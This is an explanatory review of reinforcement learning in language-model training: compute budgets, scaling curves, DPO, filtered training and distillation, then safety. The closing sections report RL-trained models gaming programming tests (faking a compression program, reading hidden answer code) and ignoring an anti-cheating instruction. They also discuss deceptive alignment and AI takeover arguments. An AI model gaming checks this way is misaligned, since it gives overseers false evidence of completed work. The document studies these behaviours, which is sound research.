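His explanation needs a qualification, because the policy gradient also raises the probability of every token in a successful answer, including the irrelevant ones. The irrelevant changes tend to cancel only because the same wording also appears in failed answers, which methods such as GRPO make less likely. Fine-tuning on successes alone discards the failures, which may be part of why it does worse.

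Millidge's account, which he calls speculative, also implies that RL can make a small, precise change to a model that already has most of the necessary knowledge, but could not teach a model a language from scratch. Programs that learned Atari games, and AlphaZero, had to learn everything from rewards, so they needed enormous amounts of practice. Developers of language models avoid this by adding "mid-training", which is further imitation training on text that resembles the planned RL tasks, so that some of the model's first attempts succeed.

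### What developers spend on RL

Heavy spending on RL is good evidence that more of it is useful, but says little about how much of a model's ability came from RL. A reader asked Byrnes why developers spend so much on RL if it teaches so little per hour, assuming that they divide compute until another hour of pretraining or RL is equally useful. Another reader answered that this equality holds only for the last hour spent. Pretraining has diminishing returns, so a developer who has already done a lot of it may gain more by spending the next hour on RL, even if pretraining produced most of the model's abilities.

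Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this trade-off in chess in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They trained models with between 5 million and 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations, and then used RL on puzzles, rewarding the models only if every move in the solution was correct. With small budgets, spending almost everything on pretraining worked best. As the budget for a 20-million-parameter model grew, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32%.

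Longer pretraining also made RL more productive. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a billion-parameter language model trained on up to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text. If the two kinds of training amplify each other, the final ability can't be divided between them in fixed percentages. RL's share of the budget may not keep rising indefinitely, however. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) uses a simplified mathematical model and finds that the best share for RL first rises with the budget and then falls.

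Developers have published only a few figures on RL compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's RL took 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip), or 3.75% of its pretraining compute, and that OpenAI increased RL compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3. In June 2025, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and Kourabi, 2025) described spending on RL as generally small compared with pretraining. A month later, xAI launched Grok 4 with a chart that, on Ord's reading, showed roughly equal spending on the two.

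Some developers of specialised models now use more compute for later training than for pretraining. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), from the programming-tool company Cursor, says that Cursor increased RL 20-fold on the same base model, and that training after pretraining used more compute than pretraining had. Cursor says that 85% of the compute for the later Composer 2.5 went into "additional training and RL". RL's own share could be smaller, because the additional training can include more imitation. For example, Cursor gave Composer 2, which uses the same base model as Composer 2.5, a further round of pretraining on code.

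Estimates of RL's share of training compute across frontier models are only guesses. Byrnes uses 20%, which a reader got by asking an AI model for an estimate. Byrnes had previously guessed more than 50%, from a source he could not remember.

RL's share of compute also understates its cost, because a model writing its own attempts uses chips less efficiently than one processing existing text. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that RL uses 5–20% of a chip's maximum speed, compared with 15–35% for pretraining. At the midpoints of those ranges, the same number of calculations costs twice as much in RL.

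Preparing for RL also takes time and money. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* says that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet made it better at many useful tasks. OpenAI didn't have time to run the experiments and gather the high-quality data it would have needed to match GPT-4.5's compute with more post-training.

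### How performance grows with RL compute

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to find out whether short RL runs can predict the results of longer ones. Most experiments trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics. They fitted its success rate on held-out problems with an S-shaped curve:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_C$ is the success rate after $C$ units of RL compute, $R_0$ is the starting rate, and $A$ is the ceiling the curve approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute that produces half the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. For the paper's own recipe, ScaleRL, $B$ was about 2. With that value, a model that starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 60% would improve as follows.

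| RL compute | Success rate | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| One third of $C_{\text{mid}}$ | 24% | 10% |
| $C_{\text{mid}}$ | 40% | 50% |
| 3 times $C_{\text{mid}}$ | 56% | 90% |
| 10 times $C_{\text{mid}}$ | 59.6% | 99% |

The forecasts were accurate. In one run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the results up to 100,000. But the ceiling depended on the training setup. In one test, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 52% to 61%. Allowing longer reasoning also raised it. A larger model had a higher ceiling too, and it passed the smaller model's final result with a sixth of the RL compute. The ceiling therefore applies only to a particular model, set of problems and training recipe, and a developer who reaches it can change any of these.

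Other studies suggest that such forecasts work only in some cases. Cheng and colleagues found that their reliability varied with the training data and the subject of the test. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that not every RL task follows a predictable curve. It also suggests that RL may follow different scaling laws from pretraining, because its training data keep changing as the model learns. Among frontier developers, Meta reports that its Muse Spark model improved log-linearly with the number of RL steps, so each tenfold increase in steps produced about the same gain. Meta measured this on the training problems, so the result does not show how much the model improved on new ones.

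### Whether the next scale-up will be different

When RL gives disappointing results, people often reply that developers have not yet tried it properly. Each RL task needs an environment, which consists of the software the model acts in and a way to score the result. Perhaps the environments so far have been poor, and good ones would produce a sudden jump in ability.

*Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that better RL environments would help keep AI progress on trend but not push it above the trend. Better environments were already responsible for much of the progress in late 2024 and 2025, it says, and AI has advanced fairly steadily because developers keep finding improvements, each of which looks like a breakthrough to the people working on it. The paper applies the same reasoning to fixing mistakes in large training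 runs. It estimates that even if those fixes were as useful as quadrupling compute, they would amount to only about half a year of progress.

The argument is compatible with a great deal of RL. Redwood estimates that training on one hard programming environment costs between \$10 and \$1,000 in compute, based on 100 to 1,000 attempts at \$0.10 to \$1 each. It considers a similar amount reasonable for building the environment, and thinks a large developer could afford a billion dollars in total, enough for a million environments at \$1,000 each. Redwood also accepts that RL probably pushed progress somewhat above trend in 2025. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (January 2026) credit major gains to increased RL compute. Both claims can be true because RL may be the main source of recent progress without making progress faster than before.

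### The mathematical results of 2026

Mathematics suits RL well, and results in it have improved quickly. In October 2025, Ord called reasoning models' success at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, a big win for RL. He added that mathematics was one of the subjects developers had chosen for the extra training.

The people who set Olympiad problems already know the answers, so the contest tests skill rather than discovery. AI systems have since made discoveries, in the sense defined earlier, by producing new results on open questions. One of these is the unit distance conjecture, posed by Paul Erdős in 1946, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

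Byrnes thinks these discoveries are small compared with what RL achieved in Go. Mathematicians with the right background can follow the unit distance result using concepts they already have, whereas AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero surpassed centuries of human knowledge in days. He thinks today's models learn human mathematics by imitation, and RL makes a small but useful change at the end.

The results alone cannot show whether he is right. OpenAI made o1, o3 and GPT-5 by adding large amounts of RL to pretrained models, but leading developers rarely publish details such as how long each attempt was. A new model may also differ from its predecessor in size, pretraining data and the time it spends on each problem, any of which could have raised its score.

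Isolating RL's contribution would require comparing an RL-trained model with one of the same size, trained with as much compute but without RL, and giving both the same number of attempts. One of Byrnes's readers suggested a cheaper test, giving a 2026 frontier base model a thousand attempts at recent competition problems. That might still not isolate RL's contribution, because the base model's training text could include solutions written by earlier models trained with RL.

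## How close do offline training and distillation come to online RL?

A developer who gives up online RL can still train a model on a fixed set of preference comparisons, scored past attempts, the model's own successful attempts, or a stronger model's output. How much of online RL's gain each method recovers depends largely on where the examples come from.

### How DPO learns from comparisons

The DPO loss, given earlier, compares a response that people chose with one that they rejected. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from the goal of RLHF, which is to earn a high reward without drifting far from the starting model $\pi_0$. For a given reward $r(x,y)$, the ideal balance between the two is the model

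$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ sets the penalty for drifting and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Calculating $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, which nobody can do. But the equation can be solved for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\, s(y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Here $s(y)$ is, as before, the change in the response's log probability since training began. In a standard model of human choice, people prefer $y^{+}$ to $y^{-}$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y^{+}) - r(x,y^{-}))$. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel and leave $\sigma(\beta[s(y^{+}) - s(y^{-})])$. The DPO loss is minus the logarithm of this probability, so minimising it fits the language model directly to people's choices.

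Each pair affects the model's parameters in proportion to how wrong the model still is about it. At the start, $s$ is 0 for both responses and the pair has a weight of 0.5. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight falls to 0.1 once training has raised the likelihood of the chosen response relative to the rejected one by a factor of $e^{22}$, or about 3.6 billion. Over a 200-token response, that is an advantage of only about 12% per token.

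Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on sentiment control, summarisation and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. DPO did at least as well as RLHF with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the online algorithm that GRPO is based on.

However, DPO's loss depends only on the ratio between the two responses, so training can reduce it by making both less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further. The lost probability then goes to responses that nobody compared. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three possible responses. The starting model produces the first two 50% of the time each and never produces the third. People prefer the first to the second. A model that produces the first 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time has a perfect DPO loss, because it never produces the rejected response. RLHF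 avoids this outcome because its penalty prevents the model from producing responses that the starting model never would.

### Comparisons between online and offline training

In 2024, two groups compared online and offline training more carefully. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) used the same loss for both, a close relative of DPO's. The trained models had 770 million parameters, and an 11-billion-parameter model stood in for human judges. Offline runs trained on a fixed set of response pairs labelled by the larger model. Online runs used the same pairs to train a preference model, which then labelled new responses from the model being trained.

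On all four datasets, the online runs reached higher peak performance and generally did better at the same distance from the starting model. The lead was largest on the summarization and helpfulness datasets. Tang and colleagues matched the runs by this distance rather than by compute. Online training uses more compute, so the comparison does not show which method performs better on the same budget.

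They then tried to close the gap by improving the offline data. In one test, they saved every pair from an online run and trained a new model on them. Training on the pairs in their original order would have reproduced the online run exactly. Training on them in random order did little better than ordinary offline training on three of the four datasets, although a small amount of shuffling did no harm. Training offline on responses from a finished online model also helped very little, even though these were much better than the original responses. Using data close to what the starting model would write did help.

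Xu and colleagues compared DPO with PPO on dialogue and programming. In dialogue, with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, GPT-4 preferred PPO's response 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, with the rest ties. The gap was far larger on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. There, a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model solved 15.2% of the test problems after supervised fine-tuning, 22.4% after PPO and none after DPO. (Each method could write 1,000 programs per problem and submit 10.)

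A score of zero means training broke the model, and Xu and colleagues report that it wrote many meaningless snippets. The DPO pairs were correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, not the model's own attempts. An iterative version of DPO that used fresh samples still solved only 3.2%. But on APPS, another programming benchmark, the 7-billion-parameter model did slightly better with supervised fine-tuning than with PPO.

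Later work found that online DPO could match RL. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and varied how often the latest weights were copied to the model generating the training responses. Offline DPO used only responses from the starting model. Online DPO and GRPO copied the weights after every update, and "semi-online" runs did so less often. The mathematics columns show accuracy, and the last column shows how often a GPT-4 judge preferred the model's answers on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions.

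| Training | MATH500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4% | 33.9% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 36.4% | 53.2% |
| Semi-online DPO, every 100 updates | 58.9% | 39.3% | Not tested |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 updates | 57.2% | 39.4% | 81.6% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 39.6% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% | 75.2% |

Offline DPO achieved 56% of online DPO's gain on MATH500, 44% on NuminaMath and 46% on AlpacaEval. Refreshing the samples every 100 updates was enough to close the gap in mathematics. However, the models were small and were not prompted to produce the long, separate reasoning that RL elicits from larger models.

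The offline result in mathematics also depended on outcomes. The starting model wrote several solutions to each problem, a program checked the answers, and each training pair consisted of one correct and one incorrect solution. The method counts as RL-free here because it has no online loop, but outcomes still determined what the model learned to do. It is therefore a better substitute for RLVR than for a method that ignores outcomes.

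### Why fresh samples help if they add no information

In RLHF, the advantage of online training is puzzling. The reward model learns from the same comparisons that DPO uses, and the fresh samples come from a model the developer already has. Under the data processing inequality, processing data cannot add information about its source, so passing the comparisons through a reward model can only lose information. The advantage is not puzzling in RLVR, because each time the program checks a new answer, it adds information that was not in the original dataset.

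*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury et al., 2025) proves that online and offline training produce the same model under ideal conditions. A language model gives each response a log probability, which can serve as a score. The proof assumes that the reward models under consideration can express exactly the same scoring rules as the language models, and that training always finds the optimum. The rule that best fits the comparisons between responses is then the same for both methods, and RL only turns that rule back into a language model.

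Online and offline training differ in practice. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* trained small Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4o judged the results against human-written summaries. The online and offline runs used the same loss function, settings and human data. In the online runs, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the model on the best and worst.

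The 1.4-billion-parameter model won 26.2% of comparisons after supervised fine-tuning, 49.7% after offline DPO and 56.1% after online DPO with the same number of updates. Offline DPO therefore achieved about four-fifths of online DPO's gain over supervised fine-tuning, a larger share than in the Llama experiments. Offline DPO reached 52.2% with a second pass over the data and 59.3% when followed by online DPO.

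Swamy and colleagues think the explanation is that checking an answer is often simpler than producing one, which they call the generation-verification gap. For example, a short program can check a school timetable for clashes, but making one without clashes may take a long search. Neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn a simple rule than a complicated one, so a reward model can learn a simple checking rule from limited data. RL then looks for a language model that scores well by that rule. In their account, this narrows the search, whereas offline training searches among all language models, including the many whose behaviour no simple checking rule would favour.

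Their first piece of evidence is that a reward model much smaller than the summariser was almost as good at picking the best of several summaries as one the same size as the summariser. A much larger reward model did no better, but a larger summariser did produce better results. Judging summaries therefore seems to need a smaller network than writing them.

If the explanation is right, the advantage of online training should disappear when producing an answer is no harder than checking it. The results of two tests matched this prediction.

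- In one, the model wrote two-word summaries. With so few words to choose, knowing how to score a summary is nearly the same as knowing which one to write. Online DPO raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%.
- The other scored each summary with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words it shares, in order, with a hidden summary written by a person. To apply that rule, a reward model would need to know the hidden summary, in which case it could simply write it down. Online DPO scored 0.352, against 0.354 for the offline model it started from. Another pass over the offline data reached 0.358.

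The result of the two-word test has other possible explanations. Short summaries leave less room for early mistakes to cause later ones, and a fixed dataset can cover more of the good answers. The ROUGE-L test is more convincing because the summaries stayed long. Both tests used small models on one kind of task. Swamy and colleagues expect online training to have a larger advantage on agent tasks and other work that requires long-range planning, but they did not test this.

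### Copying solutions compared with scoring them

The advantage of learning from scores may also grow as models reason for longer. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman et al., 2025) compares methods that copy correct solutions with methods that use scores for the model's own attempts. In the paper's theory, a model can write up to $H$ tokens and gets one point for each token left after it solves the problem, so quicker solutions score higher.

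Suppose a model trains on $n$ examples with reasoning of length $H$. In the worst case, a model that copies solutions falls short of the best demonstrator by at least an amount proportional to $H/\sqrt{n}$. A simple method that uses scores falls short by at most an amount proportional to $H/n$. Ignoring constants and smaller factors, the shortfalls are as follows when $n$ grows in proportion to $H$.

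| Token limit $H$ and examples $n$ | Shortfall when copying, $H/\sqrt{n}$ | Shortfall when using scores, $H/n$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 |

The difference arises because correct solutions vary. A demonstrator may solve the same problem directly one time and after a long detour the next. A model that copies the demonstrator has to learn from both solutions, and without scores, nothing in the data marks the detour as a waste of tokens. This fits the result from Dylan Foster and colleagues described earlier, that imitation worked on long tasks if the demonstrator always acted the same way.

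The theorem assumes that the starting model's solutions vary a lot in how quickly they succeed, and that a reasonable share of its attempts are clearly better than its average. Copying works well when the solutions are all much alike, and scoring has little to reinforce when the model almost never does better than its average. Setlur and colleagues report that common pretrained models meet both conditions.

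They also tested the theory on an artificial task in which a version of GPT-2 had to produce a hidden sequence of tokens. One copy learned to imitate correct solutions sampled from the starting model, and another used RL with a learned verifier. RL did better, and its lead grew as the token limit and the amount of data increased together.

The theorem supports using outcomes, but it does not show that a developer has to keep collecting new attempts, as online RL does, because the scoring method in the proof learns its verifier from one fixed batch of attempts by the starting model. The proof also assumes that the demonstrator behaves fairly similarly to the starting model, so it does not cover the usual use of distillation, in which a small model learns from a far stronger one.

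### Learning from old attempts with scores

Some methods learn from a fixed collection of scored attempts at a task, good and bad. Decision Transformer, which Lili Chen, Kevin Lu and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains a model to predict the next action at each step of these attempts, given the situation and the total reward still to come. To use the model, someone enters a high reward and lets it predict the actions. Safety pretraining, mentioned earlier, works similarly but uses labels for good and bad behaviour instead of rewards.

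Such a model can pick out the best behaviour in its data, but it has trouble combining parts of different attempts, such as three recorded attempts at a maze.

| Attempt | Route | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, dead end | 0 |
| 2 | A, D, side door | 0.5 |
| 3 | C, B, exit | 1 |

The best route from A goes to B and then to the exit. But no attempt that began at A scored 1, and the only one that went from A to B failed. If the model is at A and is asked for a high score, it will probably go to D.

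Offline RL can make the connection by estimating the value $Q(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in situation $s$:

$$Q(s,a) = r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward and $s'$ is the situation that follows. The third attempt shows that the exit is reachable from B, so going from A to B gets a value of 1, although nobody has ever travelled the whole route.

The maximum in this formula also causes the method's main difficulty, because it can select an action that appears nowhere in the data. Suppose ten untried actions are each worth 0.5 and the network's estimates are wrong by up to 0.4 in either direction. The highest estimate will probably be above 0.8, and the formula passes that error back to every earlier step. An online learner would try the action, get a worse result than predicted and correct the estimate. An offline learner can't try it, so designers usually make its estimates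 pessimistic for unfamiliar actions. This keeps the learner close to what the dataset covers, which limits how much it can improve.

Joining attempts together is even harder for language models. In the maze, two attempts can meet at B. But a language model's situation is all the text so far, and the model can only add to that text, so two solutions to the same problem never share a situation again after the first token that differs. To combine them, the network has to recognise that two different texts have reached an equivalent point in the argument.

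Offline RL can still beat imitation. Setlur and colleagues cite earlier work outside language modelling that found it did so when many actions led to a good result in most situations. Precise choices then matter at only a few points, which scores help to identify. But whatever algorithm a developer uses, it needs new attempts to find an idea that no recorded attempt contains.

### Training on a model's own successes

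A model can also produce its own demonstrations through the rejection sampling described earlier. STaR, published by Eric Zelikman and colleagues in 2022, applies this to the model's written reasoning over several rounds. If the model gets a question wrong, it is given the correct answer and tries to write reasoning that leads to it. With this method, a 6-billion-parameter model reached 72.5% on a test of common-sense questions, compared with 60.0% when trained to give the answer directly. ReST-EM, published by Google DeepMind in 2023, used a similar method on mathematics and programming, with larger models and more samples per problem. It did better than fine-tuning on solutions written by people, though extra rounds eventually stopped helping.

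A short calculation shows how close the first update in such methods is to RL. Let $p$ be the chance that the model answers a particular question correctly. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the expected reward is simply $p$, and the policy gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\, p = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\,r\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

Training only on correct answers averages the same quantity over successes:

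$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;\middle|\; r = 1\right] = \frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{p} = \nabla_\theta \log p$$

Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* that RL and filtered training update the model in the same direction and differ only in the size of the update. In a finite sample where $K$ of $N$ attempts are correct, both methods add up the same $K$ terms, but RL divides the sum by $N$ and filtered training divides it by $K$.

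Dividing by $K$ gives difficult questions more influence. Suppose a model gets 8 of 16 attempts right on one question and 1 of 16 on another. RL gives the successes on the easier question eight times as much total weight, while filtered training counts the two questions equally. Even this difference disappears if the developer samples the same number of attempts per question and pools all the successes into one training set, because the easier question then contributes eight times as many examples.

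Filtered training also discards failures, which, as mentioned earlier, may be one reason it does worse than RL. But Tajwar and colleagues show that subtracting the average reward over all attempts, including failures, doesn't change the expected update and only reduces random variation between samples. So when filtered training does worse than RL, it may be because of noise and outdated samples rather than a different goal.

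The match is exact only for samples from the current model. After the first update, the stored successes come from an older version, and the two methods' updates increasingly differ until the developer collects new ones. Tajwar and colleagues' method divides by the number of successes but draws new samples at every step. They report that it beat GRPO in every setting they tried and, in some reasoning tests with a perfect checker, matched it with up to 20 times less sampling. Weighting examples the way imitation does is therefore not a disadvantage when the samples are fresh.

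Whether a ban on RL would cover filtered training depends on the wording. A developer could comply with a ban on named algorithms by running ordinary supervised fine-tuning on filtered attempts. A ban on online loops would cover STaR, which repeats this process, but arguably not a single round, so the ban would have to specify how many rounds count as a loop. Lanchantin and colleagues' results suggest that this distinction would be hard to maintain, since their model did as well in mathematics with new samples every 100 updates as with new samples every update.

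A more consistent rule would apply whenever results decide which of its own attempts a model learns from. That would cover filtered training and the offline DPO runs in mathematics. It fits the concern about reward hacking better, because code that passes the tests without solving the problem gets through a filter as easily as it earns a reward. But it would also restrict practices that few people consider RL, such as removing wrong answers from a set of model-written examples before fine-tuning on it.

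### Distillation from a stronger model

The most successful substitute for online RL on published benchmarks is to train on the outputs of a model that already reasons well. DeepSeek compared this with RL when it released R1. It trained one copy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B with large-scale RL for over 10,000 steps and fine-tuned another on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1.

| Test | After RL | After distillation from R1 |
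|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH500 | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA (science) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

For a small model, imitation beat RL by a wide margin and needed much less computing power, not counting what was used to train R1. Excluding R1's training makes sense only for a developer who can download R1 instead of having to build a teacher. DeepSeek concluded that distillation was economical and effective, but that going beyond the current limits might still require stronger base models and larger-scale RL.

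A much smaller set of examples can also work. In 2025, a group led by Stanford researchers made a model called s1 by fine-tuning an instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-32B on 1,000 difficult questions, with worked solutions from one of Google's Gemini reasoning models. Fine-tuning raised the model's score on the AIME from about 27% to 50%. The score reached 57% when a program extended the model's reasoning by adding the word "wait" whenever it was about to end early. A thousand examples are hardly enough to teach a model much mathematics, so they more likely trained it to use abilities it already had, as RL seems to do in many of the experiments described earlier.

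Setlur and colleagues found that sampling several answers and using a verifier to select one did better than s1 across a range of token budgets. This agrees with their theory, but the method searches for better answers during use and does not train the model to reason better.

On-policy distillation, which uses the student's own attempts, can do better still. In 2025, Alibaba's Qwen team tested it on an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned from a teacher's fixed outputs and scored 55.0% on the AIME. RL raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation from a larger model raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. With 64 attempts per problem, RL left the share of problems solved at 90.0%, while on-policy distillation raised it to 93.3%. That difference is only one problem on a 30-problem test, but it fits the finding by Yue and colleagues that distillation can widen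 the range of problems a model solves.

These results weaken the claim that a model can reach a given level only through RL of its own. They do much less for premise 2, because the teachers had usually gained their reasoning skills through RL. As with the chess networks that copied Stockfish, somebody first has to build the stronger player. A student may exceed its teacher in places, by averaging out its errors or combining several teachers, but a developer who relies on distillation mostly follows the frontier and does not advance it. If every developer gave up outcome-based RL, there would be no new RL-trained teachers to copy. (Whether a student also picks up its teacher's undesirable traits is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

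Distillation also happens by accident. People post the answers of RL-trained models online, and developers collect those pages for pretraining. DeepSeek acknowledged in 2025 that the web pages used to train R1's base model included many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that the base model might have learned from them indirectly. A developer could therefore avoid RL and deliberate distillation and still benefit from other companies' RL. To prevent this, it would have to identify model-written text reliably or exclude most text published since reasoning models appeared in late 2024, and its model would then lose whatever else it could have learned from that text.

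## Is a model trained without outcome-based RL safer?

Giving up a stronger training method makes sense only if the weaker one is safer. Advocates of imitation hope that a model trained to behave like humans will stay within the limits humans observe, whereas a model rewarded for results may do anything that achieves them.

### Would an imitator of humans take over?

Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced AI trained to imitate people would very probably not seize control of humanity and then cause or allow its extinction.

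1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
2. If someone did, very few people in that position would accept human extinction.
3. An advanced imitation learner will probably imitate humans well.
4. It will therefore probably not do something that no human has done and that hardly anyone would want to do.

Imitation training pushes a model towards being indistinguishable from a person, and a model that took over the world would be very easy to distinguish from a person. Cohen and Hutter think this puts the burden of proof on anyone who predicts that imitation training would produce such a model, and they answer six arguments that it would.

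One of the six objections comes from the AI researcher David Krueger. If the training data include a shopkeeper's orders, and every order happens to be the most profitable one possible, the model might learn "earn as much as possible" and follow it to extremes, because that rule is simpler than "order what a shopkeeper would order". Cohen and Hutter reply that the model has to account for the whole dataset, and that acting like a human in most situations but optimally in a few is a more complicated rule than acting like a human in all of them. Also, no person has ever acted optimally in the sense that makes the objection frightening, which would mean taking over the world to be certain of good sales.

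Another argument, adapted from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues on deceptive alignment, is that training might produce a network with a goal-directed part that imitates people only to avoid being changed, then pursues its own goal once the developer starts using the model. Cohen and Hutter point out that the original examples involved RL agents, and they give two reasons to doubt that imitation would have this result. First, predicting people doesn't require any part of the network to represent the fact that it runs on a computer on Earth, or to have goals about what happens after the current prediction. Second, during training the deceptive part would only have to approve an imitation that the rest of the network had produced. A fixed "yes" would work equally well, so updates that improve prediction should gradually remove the deceptive part. They admit that this second reason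 is not conclusive, because it depends on how developers design future networks.

Their conclusion does not extend to RL agents or other systems that plan over long periods, which developers train to be "as competent as possible, not as human-like as possible". They recommend that regulators restrict those systems more than imitation learners.

The argument covers only extinction after a takeover. A good imitator of people would still sometimes lie or commit fraud, because people do. The third premise also becomes weaker as the model becomes more capable. The chess models described earlier surpassed their demonstrators only by playing differently from them, so a superhuman model is not a faithful imitation. A company could also run a million copies of a model at many times human speed. No group of people has ever been in that position, so the fact that nobody has taken over the world is weaker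 evidence of what the copies could do.

### Why optimising results might make a model ruthless

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), Byrnes (2026) agrees that imitation is the safer kind of training but expects it to be outcompeted. He observes that an AI choosing actions at random would never build a successful company or found a new science. If an AI can do such things, something must explain how it finds the rare actions that work, and he thinks only two explanations are realistic.

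Byrnes uses "consequentialism" to mean searching for actions that bring about a desired result. RL and planning algorithms work this way, and they use any means available unless their designers find a way to stop them. He argues that such training changes the meaning of harmless-sounding goals. A penalty for lying teaches the AI to avoid getting caught, and a reward for making someone happy could lead it to drug them.

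The other explanation is imitation. An AI that predicts what a skilled person would do and then does it isn't ruthless by default, because most of the people it copies aren't. Byrnes thinks this is why today's language models are mostly not ruthless.

He does not conclude that the world will be safe if developers keep using language models. He thinks that either these models will keep relying on imitation and never become superintelligent, while some other kind of AI does, or developers will make them optimise results so well that they go far beyond human knowledge and lose the safety that came from imitation. If he is right, imitation both limits the models' capabilities and makes them safer, so a developer can't remove the limit without losing the safety.

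Humans are an obvious counterexample, because they also learn from results and most are not ruthless. Byrnes attributes this to social instincts that evolution built into the brain. He thinks AI designers could probably build something similar into AI, but says nobody yet knows how to write a reward that would do it.

One reader suggested that a language model might keep its human-like goals during RL because it had learned to imitate humans first. In reply, Byrnes imagined millions of language models sealed in a box for thousands of years, with the task of making as much scientific progress as humanity has made since prehistory. They would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, errors would build up, so he thinks they would have to test whether each idea works. Over the centuries, what they learned from those tests would outweigh everything they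 had learned from human text.

This thought experiment concerns a far more extreme case than current training. Byrnes doubts that language models could do the task, and he thinks RL has so far changed them only slightly. The argument therefore gives no reason to expect a model to become ruthless after any particular amount of RL. Another reader noted that the chess computer Deep Blue was designed solely to win but would never have bribed a judge, because it could only choose chess moves. Byrnes accepted that narrow systems can be safe in this way, but said people would eventually build AIs that run companies and do original science.

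His argument also does not depend on whether training involves RL. AlphaGo's search chose moves for their expected results even in the version trained only on human games. A developer could avoid outcome-based RL in training and still bring back the problem by adding a powerful search for plans that achieve a goal.

### Cheating that training rewarded

The clearest evidence that outcome rewards cause bad behaviour comes from experiments that test the same model before and after RL. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two openly available models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B, on programming tasks that a model could pass by cheating. Both models found ways to cheat without being told how. When the task was to write a compression program, for example, one trick was to save the data uncompressed in a separate file, return a short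 string as the "compressed" version, and "decompress" it by reading the file. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its chain of thought before cheating.

The trained models also cheated more often than the originals on tasks they had not been trained on, including a chess match against Stockfish. But they usually stopped after the first trick they tried, even when a little exploration would have revealed a better one. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had learned a set of useful tricks and a mild tendency to use them, not a general drive to get reward.

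During training, they also added an instruction that forbade cheating in the strongest terms. Cheating fell briefly and then recovered, because it still earned the reward. In the transcripts they read, the models never mentioned the instruction.

Cheating by commercial models is harder to trace to its cause. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depends heavily on how METR counts such attempts.

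| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It also does not say RL caused the cheating, and it notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

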